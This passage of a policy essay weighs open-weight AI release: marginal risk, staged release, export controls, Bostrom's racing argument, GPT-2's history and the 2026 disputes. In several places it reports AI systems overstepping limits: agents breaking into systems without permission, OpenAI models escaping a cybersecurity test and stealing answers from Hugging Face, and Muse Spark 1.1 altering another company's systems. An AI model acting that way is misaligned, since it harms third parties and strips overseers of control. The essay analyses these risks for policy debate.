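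*Marginal risk is BS* raises another objection. There are only about three to ten frontier developers, so one developer might account for a tenth to a third of the total risk. If the total is unacceptable, a share that large may be too.

Marginal risk is a reasonable way to estimate what withholding one model would achieve, but governments also need a fixed baseline to tell whether the combined risk has become too high. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* doesn't fully solve this problem because it reserves the most intensive checks for open models that surpass the closed frontier. An equally dangerous model could face lighter checks a year later only because closed models had improved.

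### What people learn from early releases

Waiting for better knowledge before releasing anything can be self-defeating. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that many of a technology's effects become evident only once people use it widely. Releasing weaker models early lets people discover problems while the likely harm is still small.

Open models also let outsiders check developers' work. Kapoor and colleagues note that researchers can't reproduce a study that used a closed model if the company has since withdrawn the model. Safety filters can also block legitimate research, such as simulating how people behave in abusive online discussions. Even with the weights, researchers usually need the training data to find out where a model's biases came from.

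Defenders can build on the models they study. The winning team in the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and repair software flaws. OpenAI turned its gpt-oss models into classifiers for unsafe content. Thinking Machines believes hosted fine-tuning provides most of these benefits while letting the provider withdraw access, so the benefits aren't always a reason to publish weights.

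*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* argues that open models at the level of ability it discusses reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because they help outside researchers work on safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. But they also help outsiders make AI more capable, and the essay acknowledges that its overall conclusion depends on difficult estimates.

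Strict control would also give a few companies more power. The developer of a closed model decides alone what the model will and won't do, even if schools, hospitals and news organisations all rely on it. If they all use the same model, a single fault may affect them all at once. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two security flaws that affected computers around the world because so many used the same companies' processors. Open models give people more AI products to choose from, but they are unlikely to reduce the concentration of power among chipmakers.

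Regulation can add to this imbalance. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that open developers who cross certain thresholds face uncertain liability under standards based mainly on closed companies' practices. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to deal with that uncertainty than small laboratories can.

This is a good case for publishing models whose worst likely misuse is tolerable, but a weaker one for publishing much stronger models, because defenders may learn little about a new danger from a model that can't cause it.

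### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a "normal technology", comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies such as the internet. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, separates the invention of new methods from the development of useful products and their spread through society. Companies have to build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators before a new capability has much economic effect, so institutions have time to adjust.

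In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that governments should meet a high bar before taking extraordinary measures against AI. They consider a measure more extraordinary the more of these features it has:

- It restricts people because of harm that hasn't yet happened.
- It restricts people who wouldn't be directly responsible for the harm.
- It bypasses normal democratic processes, for example through emergency powers.

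They don't rule out such measures but think these need stronger justification than ordinary laws, especially if there are less restrictive alternatives. Controlling nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy, inspections and military confrontation. Like Toner, they think AI would be harder to contain, because nothing it requires is as hard to do without as enriched uranium is for nuclear weapons. To stop AI from spreading, a government might have to license model releases and restrict open research.

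Kapoor and Narayanan also point to past overreaction. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer who had released some. It later lifted many of the restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. This is a good warning about overestimating danger, but it is less relevant to a model that could help someone start a pandemic, because encryption mostly protects people.

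Kapoor and Narayanan instead propose resilience, which means making society better at withstanding attacks from any source. They want to help hospitals, schools and small businesses find weaknesses in their systems, and to improve the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. They admit that this requires many public bodies to cooperate and that the US government is poor at such cooperation. If governments neglect resilience, Kapoor and Narayanan expect them to impose harsher and less effective controls later, which would be close to the outcome Collingridge feared.

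*AI is not normal technology* replies that gradual effects don't show that AI resembles earlier technologies, because they might be gradual only at first. A legal scholar's review in Jotwell notes that the argument from gradual effects also doesn't apply to laws against harms AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

### Does slow adoption also slow misuse?

Kapoor and Narayanan themselves say that an attacker can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. A hospital buying an AI security tool has to find the money, test the tool and make sure it won't disrupt patient care. A criminal gang needs hardware and practice, but not a regulator's approval or a product that works every time.

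Slow adoption could make misuse worse by delaying defenders more than attackers. Suppose a gang takes six weeks to put a new model to use and a hospital takes 18 months. The hospital would be at a disadvantage for more than 16 months, even if both got the model on the same day.

Some evidence suggests that defenders can do well with freely available tools. For years, freely downloadable programs have found software flaws on a scale that humans couldn't match. These programs became mainly defensive tools, partly because security teams had better access than attackers to the systems they were testing. But Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a while in the internet's early years, when teenagers could take down major websites. Kapoor and Narayanan also expect AI to put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk.

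Slow adoption may be more useful against loss of control, because an AI system can do less damage if institutions haven't yet put it in charge of payments or machinery. The protection is only partial, since AI agents in 2026 broke into systems they had no permission to use.

### What governments can still control

A government that can't recall a model can still act at several other points.

| Where to act | What it could achieve | What could get around it |
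|---|---|---|
| Chips | Slow the training of future large models | Renting the few chips needed to run an existing model |
| Hosting services | Stop companies from running a banned model | Private computers and foreign hosts |
| Distribution sites | Make weights and altered versions harder to find | Existing copies and direct file-sharing |
| DNA suppliers | Block dangerous orders regardless of which model the buyer used | Suppliers that don't screen orders |
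| Harmful uses | Punish fraud, hacking and abusive images | Anonymous offenders and those abroad |
| Testing before the next release | Find dangerous abilities before publication makes them permanent | Developers that the rules don't cover |

Hosting services and distribution sites are promising places to govern AI because most people use them for convenience. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls, also argues that policymakers should look to the companies that provide access to models. But the Hugging Face investigation showed that it can be hard to tell defensive work from an attack.

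Only testing before release can prevent a dangerous model from becoming public. It is therefore the most valuable control for open-weight models, and probably the one that early spread has weakened least.

### The US review and its reported exemption

In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before their release, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). On 4 August, the White House showed leading companies a framework for voluntary tests. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that open models would be exempt. People familiar with the plan said it covered only closed American models with the most advanced hacking skills. Xinhua adds that open models could face review later if their abilities improved sharply.

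Hess (2026), in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*, reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that it was unclear which models it covered. The evidence for the exemption therefore comes from press reports. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that a coalition from the left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. These developers may have avoided the tests, but they also know less than their larger competitors about rules that could later apply to them.

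MacCarthy uses two Meta models to argue against exempting open-weight models from testing. During security testing, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a mistake in the test setup and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta can't withdraw a model once its weights are public, so it would be strange to exempt Muse Spark 1.2 while testing a closed model that Meta can still withdraw.

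Testers can remove an open model's safeguards and measure what it is capable of without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This addresses the common objection that testing the safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. A mandatory system would also face legal questions. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) says it is unclear whether US law treats weights as speech and recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system.

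### The limits of export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule controlling exports of the weights of some closed models. The rule excluded published weights, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule.

The government's June 2026 controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 had a much broader effect than its order required. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic needed a licence to give any foreign person access, even inside the US. The company couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone.

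Controlling exports of open models would mean checking who downloads them, which would effectively end open release. Another article in Just Security adds that export controls do little to stop domestic misuse. Tech Policy Press' *AI Export Controls Need a Touchup, Not an Overhaul* warns that broad rules could push developers to other countries and leave the government knowing less about where models go.

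*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October 2026, the US hadn't banned Chinese open models or put their developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named foreign organisations. It was relying on limits on government purchases, technical measures against distillation and support for American open models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said sanctions were "on the table". Sanctions might at least discourage future releases.

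### Tiered and staged release

Tiered release restricts access to a model according to its risk. Özcan and colleagues propose letting developers publish most models freely but limiting downloads of the riskiest useful ones to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank restricts access to medical data. Other researchers could use a model in a controlled environment without receiving its weights. Some models might never be safe enough to publish, which would leave most of the world without direct access to them.

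Model weights are hard to keep private once approved users can download them. Meta initially offered LLaMA 1 to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights soon leaked online. Medical databases can leak too, but a leaked model can also give strangers a new capability.

Thinking Machines proposes releasing a model in stages, starting with hosted access for a small group, then monitored public access, and perhaps publication of the weights. Along the way, vetted defenders could fine-tune the model and vetted researchers could study its internal workings. At each stage, the developer would choose the most open option that the evidence supports, and it could stop before publishing the weights.

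This staged approach is close to Collingridge's advice because the developer can reverse every step except publication. But Thinking Machines hasn't yet said what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or what should make a developer stop. Without those rules, a company could go through all the stages and still publish because its rivals had.

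## Will open release be remembered as empowerment or as a mistake?

Historians could still judge open release to have been either empowerment or a mistake. To judge it fairly, they will need to consider more than the outcome, because a release can turn out well or badly whether or not it was a sensible decision. The argument goes back to 2015, when OpenAI's founders promised to put advanced AI in everyone's hands. Both sides have mostly agreed that AI could become extremely powerful. They disagree about whether that power is more dangerous when held by many people, some of them careless, or by a few whom nobody can hold to account.

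### The founders' case for many AIs

OpenAI began as a non-profit. In December 2015, two of its founders, Sam Altman and Elon Musk, told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted many AIs rather than a few. Altman expected OpenAI's systems to surpass human intelligence, but said everyone would be able to use them, not just a company like Google.

Levy asked whether open release would also help "Dr. Evil". Altman replied that most people are good and that together they keep the bad ones in check. He expected many AIs to do the same. He was more afraid of one AI vastly more powerful than the rest, because nothing could counteract it if it malfunctioned or Dr. Evil got hold of it.

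Within a week, the blogger Alexander (2015) objected in *Should AI Be Open?* that Levy and the founders were arguing about who would use a superhuman AI while taking for granted that someone could control it. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests her system for as long as safety requires, and Dr. Amoral, who skips the testing and so wins any fair race. Dr. Good's best hope is that the most talented researchers join her and build a large lead, but if she publishes her work, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch it on while she is still testing.

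Alexander acknowledged that his argument depends on two assumptions. One is a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly animal intelligence to far beyond human intelligence in a very short time. The other is that such a system would be difficult to control. He thought OpenAI's plan would make much more sense if AI improved slowly and stayed easy to control.

So far, AI has improved over years, and several companies have comparable models, which is closer to the world Altman and Musk described. But the AI agents that broke into other organisations' systems in 2026 make Alexander's worry about control look better founded than it did in 2015. His weakest point is probably his confidence that governments would restrain a company that used AI to gain too much power, since a government might prefer to share that power.

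Altman's position changed. By 2023 OpenAI was selling closed models. Fortune (2023) reported that he still thought stopping open-source AI would be "a real shame", but wanted the largest systems, those that might lead to superintelligence, to be treated at least as seriously as nuclear material.

### Bostrom on racing and control

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) separates the near-term effects of openness from the long-term ones. Bostrom was writing mainly about publishing source code and research ideas, but much of his reasoning also applies to weights. In the near term, he favoured almost any increase in openness because more people could use existing techniques at little cost. In the long term, he worried about how openness would affect competition between developers.

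If everyone has the same algorithms, developers differ mainly in their computing power and data, so more of them end up close to the front. Bostrom's example is a safety mechanism that takes six months to build after the rest of an AI system works. A developer with a year's lead can stop to build it, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind a less careful rival if it did the same. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one.

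The number of rivals matters too. Suppose each independently has a 10 per cent chance of being willing to go ahead without safeguards. The chance that at least one is willing is 27 per cent with three rivals and 88 per cent with twenty.

Bostrom also doubted Altman's idea that many AIs would keep one another in check. If developers all build on the same published design, their systems may share the same flaw and fail together. He added that competition among many humans did little to protect the human-like species that once lived alongside them.

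He agreed that openness makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits of AI. But it doesn't necessarily spread power evenly, as a simple model in his paper helps to show. Suppose an advanced AI requires *k* new ideas, and each researcher finds any given idea at a rate *r* a year. The chance that a group of *n* researchers finds all of them within *y* years is:

(1 − e^(−*rny*))^*k*

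If *ry* is 0.1, a lone researcher has about a 10 per cent chance of finding any one idea, and a group of ten has a 63 per cent chance. The group is then nearly seven times as likely to succeed if one idea is missing, and about 290 times as likely if three are missing. Secrecy therefore favours large groups, which can find everything themselves, while openness gives small groups a better chance by supplying most of the ideas.

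When computing power is scarce, openness helps whoever owns the most chips. This is closer to the situation in 2026, because leading models are expensive to develop. If computing power were plentiful, a small group could add the last missing idea and gain enormous power before anyone else reacted.

Bostrom also saw safety benefits in openness. Outside researchers might judge risks with less bias than a developer's own staff, and companies that expected to share the benefits of AI would have less reason to race. He considered a compromise in which developers stay open early and close later, but a promise to share AI isn't credible if the developer can withdraw it when AI becomes valuable. OpenAI did something close to this when it stopped publishing details of its leading models. Bostrom added in a footnote that going from closed to open may be easier than the reverse, which would be a disadvantage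 of starting open.

He called his conclusions tentative, but he thought closer competition was bad for the control of advanced AI, and he gave this more weight than the chance that several AIs would keep one another in check.

### What each side learned from GPT-2

OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early test of these arguments. The company trained the model in four sizes and published the smallest first. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the gaps between releases gave researchers time to look for risks in the smaller models before OpenAI decided whether to release the larger ones. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalls that many machine-learning researchers saw the delay as a publicity stunt, while people working on AI policy mostly welcomed it.

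Jeremy Howard had helped develop some of the methods behind models like GPT-2. The day after the announcement, he estimated in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) that copying the largest model would take at least a couple of months and about $100,000. He thought the delay would give people time to prepare. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily afford that sum, while many of the people trying to counter it could not. He wrote that he did not know whether OpenAI should publish.

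OpenAI published the largest version of GPT-2 that November. Researchers at Cornell had asked people to rate the credibility of the models' text out of 10. The three larger versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91, and the small increase between the last two made OpenAI more willing to publish the largest one. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

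Supporters of openness could conclude that the danger had been exaggerated and that the delay hadn't stopped capable outsiders from copying the model. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) reports that by 2024 a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20 to train. That figure isn't strictly comparable with Howard's estimate, which allowed for failed attempts at the largest size, but the drop in cost was clearly huge.

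Jack Clark, formerly OpenAI's policy director, drew a similar lesson in *Import AI 375* (2024). He thought that people who foresee AI risks are often right about what will happen but bad at predicting when, on what scale and how severely. In a passage that Willison quotes, he also warned that governments rarely give up powers. He still wanted governments to monitor what AI systems can do and how they affect society.

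Supporters of caution could reply that the delay did little harm and gave developers some practice. In 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that AI researchers would one day need historical examples of how to handle high-stakes work, and that OpenAI was creating one. Oren Etzioni, the head of a laboratory that had also used a staged release, liked the gradual approach but questioned the fanfare. That August, OpenAI predicted that the problems of large models would grow. The Decoder points out that Anthropic had much better evidence of danger when it withheld Mythos Preview seven years later.

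OpenAI's finding about misuse is weaker than it sounds, because the company made it before the largest model was public. Even if GPT-2 caused no harm at all, that would be little evidence about the dangers of a model that can build working cyberattacks. But Clark's lesson about timing is a good reason to distrust any policy that depends on a dangerous ability arriving in a particular year.

The case also showed that a single release by someone else can end a voluntary delay. An independent researcher, Conor Leahy, announced that he would publish his own copy of GPT-2, then changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others. The Brown University students who copied the model published theirs. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but Solaiman notes that they leaked after 12 days.

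### Howard's case against restriction

By 2023 Howard had become much more critical of restriction. His *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) attacked proposals to license the development of advanced models. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, any more than they can for a computer or a pen. Regulators who insisted on such a guarantee would have to keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service.

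Employees with full access could still study the weights, retrain the model and use it to build better ones. Their advantage would grow, so ambitious people would try to join these companies, bribe their staff or steal the weights. Others could spend perhaps $100 million training their own. Howard feared that only the rich and the unscrupulous would have the world's most powerful technology, and that people might never be able to undo the rules that gave it to them.

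He wanted governments to regulate harmful uses instead. Companies could disclose when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure, and governments could secure dangerous equipment such as benchtop DNA printers. He thought this would be a smaller and less invasive job than policing the world's computers.

The gap he described between insiders and the public is real. In July 2026, OpenAI said that one of the models that broke into Hugging Face was an internal research system more capable than anything it had released. Publishing a weaker model would not have closed that gap. Closing it fully would require leading companies to publish their best systems immediately and outsiders to have enough computing power to run them.

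The same incident poses a problem for Howard's claim that developing a model can't be harmful because only its use causes harm. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that OpenAI's models escaped during an internal cybersecurity test and stole the answers from Hugging Face. Howard could say that a test is a kind of use, but then rules about use would have to cover what happens inside laboratories, which is close to regulating development.

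His argument is also most persuasive if AI becomes extremely powerful, since a small advantage in an ordinary technology wouldn't threaten a society. But publishing a model would also be most dangerous in that case, so becoming more confident that AI will be extremely powerful doesn't settle the dispute.

### Three statements in five days

In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at much lower cost, and US officials considered restricting Chinese open models. Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), published on 24 July, opposed such restrictions. It began with 25 signatories, including Nvidia and Palantir (Fortune, 2026). It had 235 on 2 August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026), and Microsoft's count passed 270 the next day.

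The signatories compared open models with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet. They argued that open models give customers more control and keep a few companies from becoming single points of failure. They admitted that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but thought defenders needed tools comparable to the attackers' tools.

The comparison with software is imperfect because a programmer can read published code and see what a faulty line does, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. Outsiders can still learn a great deal by testing and altering a model.

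Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He said the company had never supported banning open models, and he called those without dangerous abilities a public good. He agreed with the letter about access and customer control. He did not agree that open models necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and he gave biology as his main counterexample.

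Amodei most feared that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the US and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. This danger was the same whether or not that government published its models. He wanted tighter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

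The next day, employees of leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools needed to deliberately slow AI development. The statement had 1,224 signatories when the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and 1,324 by 2 August. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed it, as did Clark, despite his earlier warning about government power. By one count on the first day, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3 per cent of OpenAI's and 2 per cent of Google and DeepMind's.

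They weren't asking for a slowdown yet. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about loss of control, complained that they were still understating the danger. He said that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once.

Although the statement doesn't mention open models, they matter to it for the reason Bostrom gave in 2016. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing view among AI leaders that they may soon need to slow down, but that doing so alone would put any company at too great a disadvantage. An agreement among closed developers would achieve less if others could keep improving a published model almost as good as theirs, so it would have to cover open developers too, including those in China.

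### Who gains from each position

Most of the parties to the 2026 dispute have money at stake.

| Party | What it sells | Position | How the position could help it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Chips | Signed the letter for open models | More people running their own models means more demand for chips |
| Microsoft | Cloud computing and software | Signed | Customers can rent its computers to run open models |
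| Hugging Face | Services built around shared models | Signed | More open models attract more users |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Investments in technology companies | Signed | Cheap models reduce start-ups' costs |
| OpenAI and Google | Mainly closed models, though both publish some | Signed after first abstaining | Protects their freedom to publish, but also helps competitors |
| Anthropic | Closed models | Did not sign; wants tests for all highly capable models | Costly tests could slow open competitors |
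| Z.ai | Hosted access to models that it also publishes | Argues for open release | Free weights win users from closed competitors |

Employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" may also have a stake, because a slowdown that held everyone at the present frontier could preserve their employers' lead.

David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", or using fear to win rules that would hurt its competitors. In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that Sacks compared the proposed regulator to the state agencies that license American drivers. Sacks predicted that it would create long queues for approval and give China an advantage. He said Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

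Amodei answered that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow the largest companies, including itself, and often exempt smaller ones. He also said that open models only partly solve the concentration of power, because people still need computing power to train and run them. In July, he had acknowledged that a ban on open models would protect American companies from competition. Anthropic had a large business to protect, with sales at a reported annual rate of $65 billion and a stock-market listing in preparation.

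Exempting small companies doesn't fully answer Sacks, because the strongest open developers aren't small. A closed model with a dangerous ability might pass a safety test because of its filters, while an open model with the same ability fails because users can remove them. The rule would then hurt open developers more, even if nobody intended that. That might still be fair if the open model is more dangerous. Anthropic's and Nvidia's motives don't show that their proposals are wrong.

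### The case for empowerment

The best argument for open release is that nobody can take a downloaded model away from the people who depend on it, though this same feature worries critics. Customers who had done nothing wrong lost access when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June 2026. By August the British government was reportedly studying how losing access to the best American models would harm the country. A country with a good open model on its own computers has some protection against a foreign government or a company that changes its terms.

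Cheap open models let hospitals and small firms adapt AI to their own needs, and outside researchers can check developers' claims. Defenders can use a model that won't refuse in an emergency, as Hugging Face did with GLM-5.2. If advanced AI becomes a source of political power, wide access could make it harder for any company or government to rule through it. Institutions will have time to adjust if AI spreads as gradually as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

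A historian in 2050 would have to show that open models in particular brought these benefits. Widespread prosperity wouldn't be enough, because hosted services also give people cheap AI. Better evidence would be cases in which a closed provider or a government tried to block people's access to AI and open models let them keep using it. The historian would also look for repairs and safety discoveries that depended on published weights. Investigators' records would need to show that attackers had gained comparatively little from those weights.

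### The case for a mistake

The view that open release is a mistake depends on the fact that developers can't undo it. Because a developer who waits can still publish later, waiting can be the better choice even when immediate publication looks worthwhile.

Suppose publishing a model now would bring benefits worth 10 units, and waiting a year would reduce them to 9. There is a 5 per cent chance that the model has a hidden ability that would cause 100 units of harm. The expected value of publishing now is 10 − 0.05 × 100, or 5. If the year of testing would reveal a fraction *d* of such dangers, and the developer would never publish a model it knew to be dangerous, the expected value of waiting is:

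9 × (1 − 0.05*d*) − 100 × 0.05 × (1 − *d*) = 4 + 4.55*d*

Waiting is better if the tests would catch more than about 22 per cent of the dangers. If they would catch 80 per cent, waiting is worth 7.6, about 50 per cent more than publishing immediately. The advantage mostly disappears if another developer publishes an equally dangerous model during the year.

Howard and Clark would object that restrictions are hard to reverse too. They are partly right, but governments have lifted some restrictions, and none has ever recalled a published model. The US eventually lifted many of its controls on encryption, and it lifted its June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's models after less than three weeks.

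The possibility of losing control strengthens the case for waiting. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research system involved and paused parts of its training for two weeks. It couldn't have deactivated or encrypted copies on other people's computers. The pause also suggests that a company can slow down briefly without an international agreement, though probably not for the months Bostrom had in mind.

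A historian could call open release a mistake only after tracing serious harm to a particular published model. If the harm came from misuse, the historian would also need to show that the attackers had no adequate substitute and that a delay would have given defenders time to prepare. If it came from loss of control, the clearest evidence would be an attempt to pause AI development that failed because others continued with published weights. The historian should also ask what the developer knew at release. If careful tests had found nothing, the release might have been a reasonable decision even though the result was terrible.

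### Judging a gamble by its result

A good outcome is surprisingly weak evidence that a release was wise. Suppose a historian is equally drawn to two views of a past release. On one view it had a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and on the other it had a 20 per cent chance. If no catastrophe happened, the probability that the first view is right becomes:

(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.80) ≈ 0.55

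The historian's confidence in the first view has risen only from 50 to 55 per cent. A catastrophe would have raised confidence in the second view to about 95 per cent. Ten releases without a catastrophe would raise confidence in the first view to about 89 per cent, provided each carried the same independent risk. But newer models are more capable, so a long safe record with weak models is less reassuring than this calculation implies.

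In 2026, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observed in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic began selling Mythos with added safeguards about two months after calling it too dangerous to release, and that the world had not ended. This is a fair point against the most alarmed commentators. But Anthropic sold only hosted access, and Project Glasswing had come first, so the lack of disaster could mean either that the danger was exaggerated or that the precautions worked.

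Historians will never see what would have happened if developers had made the opposite choice. If developers publish their models freely and a pandemic follows, nobody will be able to check whether the attackers would have succeeded without those models. If developers hold back, nobody will see the attacks this prevented, or the medicines and companies that people would otherwise have created. Historians could compare countries with different rules, or capabilities that developers withheld with ones they published. These comparisons would help, but attackers and models cross borders, and developers tend to withhold the capabilities they already consider most dangerous.

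### When the worst outcomes leave no fair judge

Too much concentration of power could itself be a catastrophe, so a historian can't treat restriction as the safe choice. Suppose open release has a 3 per cent chance of ending civilisation, and restriction reduces this to 1 per cent but adds a 4 per cent chance of a permanent dictatorship. Restriction is then better only if the dictatorship is less than half as bad as the end of civilisation.

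Much of the disagreement between Alexander and Howard is about how bad concentrated power would be compared with human extinction. Alexander wrote that Google taking over the world didn't "weigh on the same scale" as the likely destruction of humanity. Howard thinks extreme inequality of power could itself destroy a society. People who agreed on every probability could still disagree about which risk to take. Bostrom argues that the choice may also depend on how much someone values people already alive compared with future generations. Those alive today might gain more from faster progress, because almost 1 per cent of them die each year.

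The worst result of open release might leave nobody alive to call it a mistake. Alexander imagined a United States so afraid of its own government's nuclear monopoly that it gave plans for unstable super-weapons to every library. He thought we probably wouldn't "be around to regret our skewed priorities". If a catastrophe would kill everyone, any historian who looks back will find that it didn't happen, however likely it was. Some philosophers conclude that survivors' own survival tells them nothing about the risk, which would leave the historian's estimate in the earlier example at 50 per cent. Others think it is still evidence, which would keep the estimate at 55 per cent.

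Historians on either side of the debate over open release could learn from disasters that people survive, such as a limited outbreak or an escaped AI system that engineers stopped just in time. Several narrow escapes would suggest that open release had been a dangerous gamble, even if civilisation were flourishing in 2050.

A permanent dictatorship would distort the record differently, because historians would still exist but might not be free to write the truth. A government that owed its power to exclusive control of AI would have a strong motive to teach that restricting access to AI had saved the world, and it could deny independent researchers the models and records they needed to check that claim.
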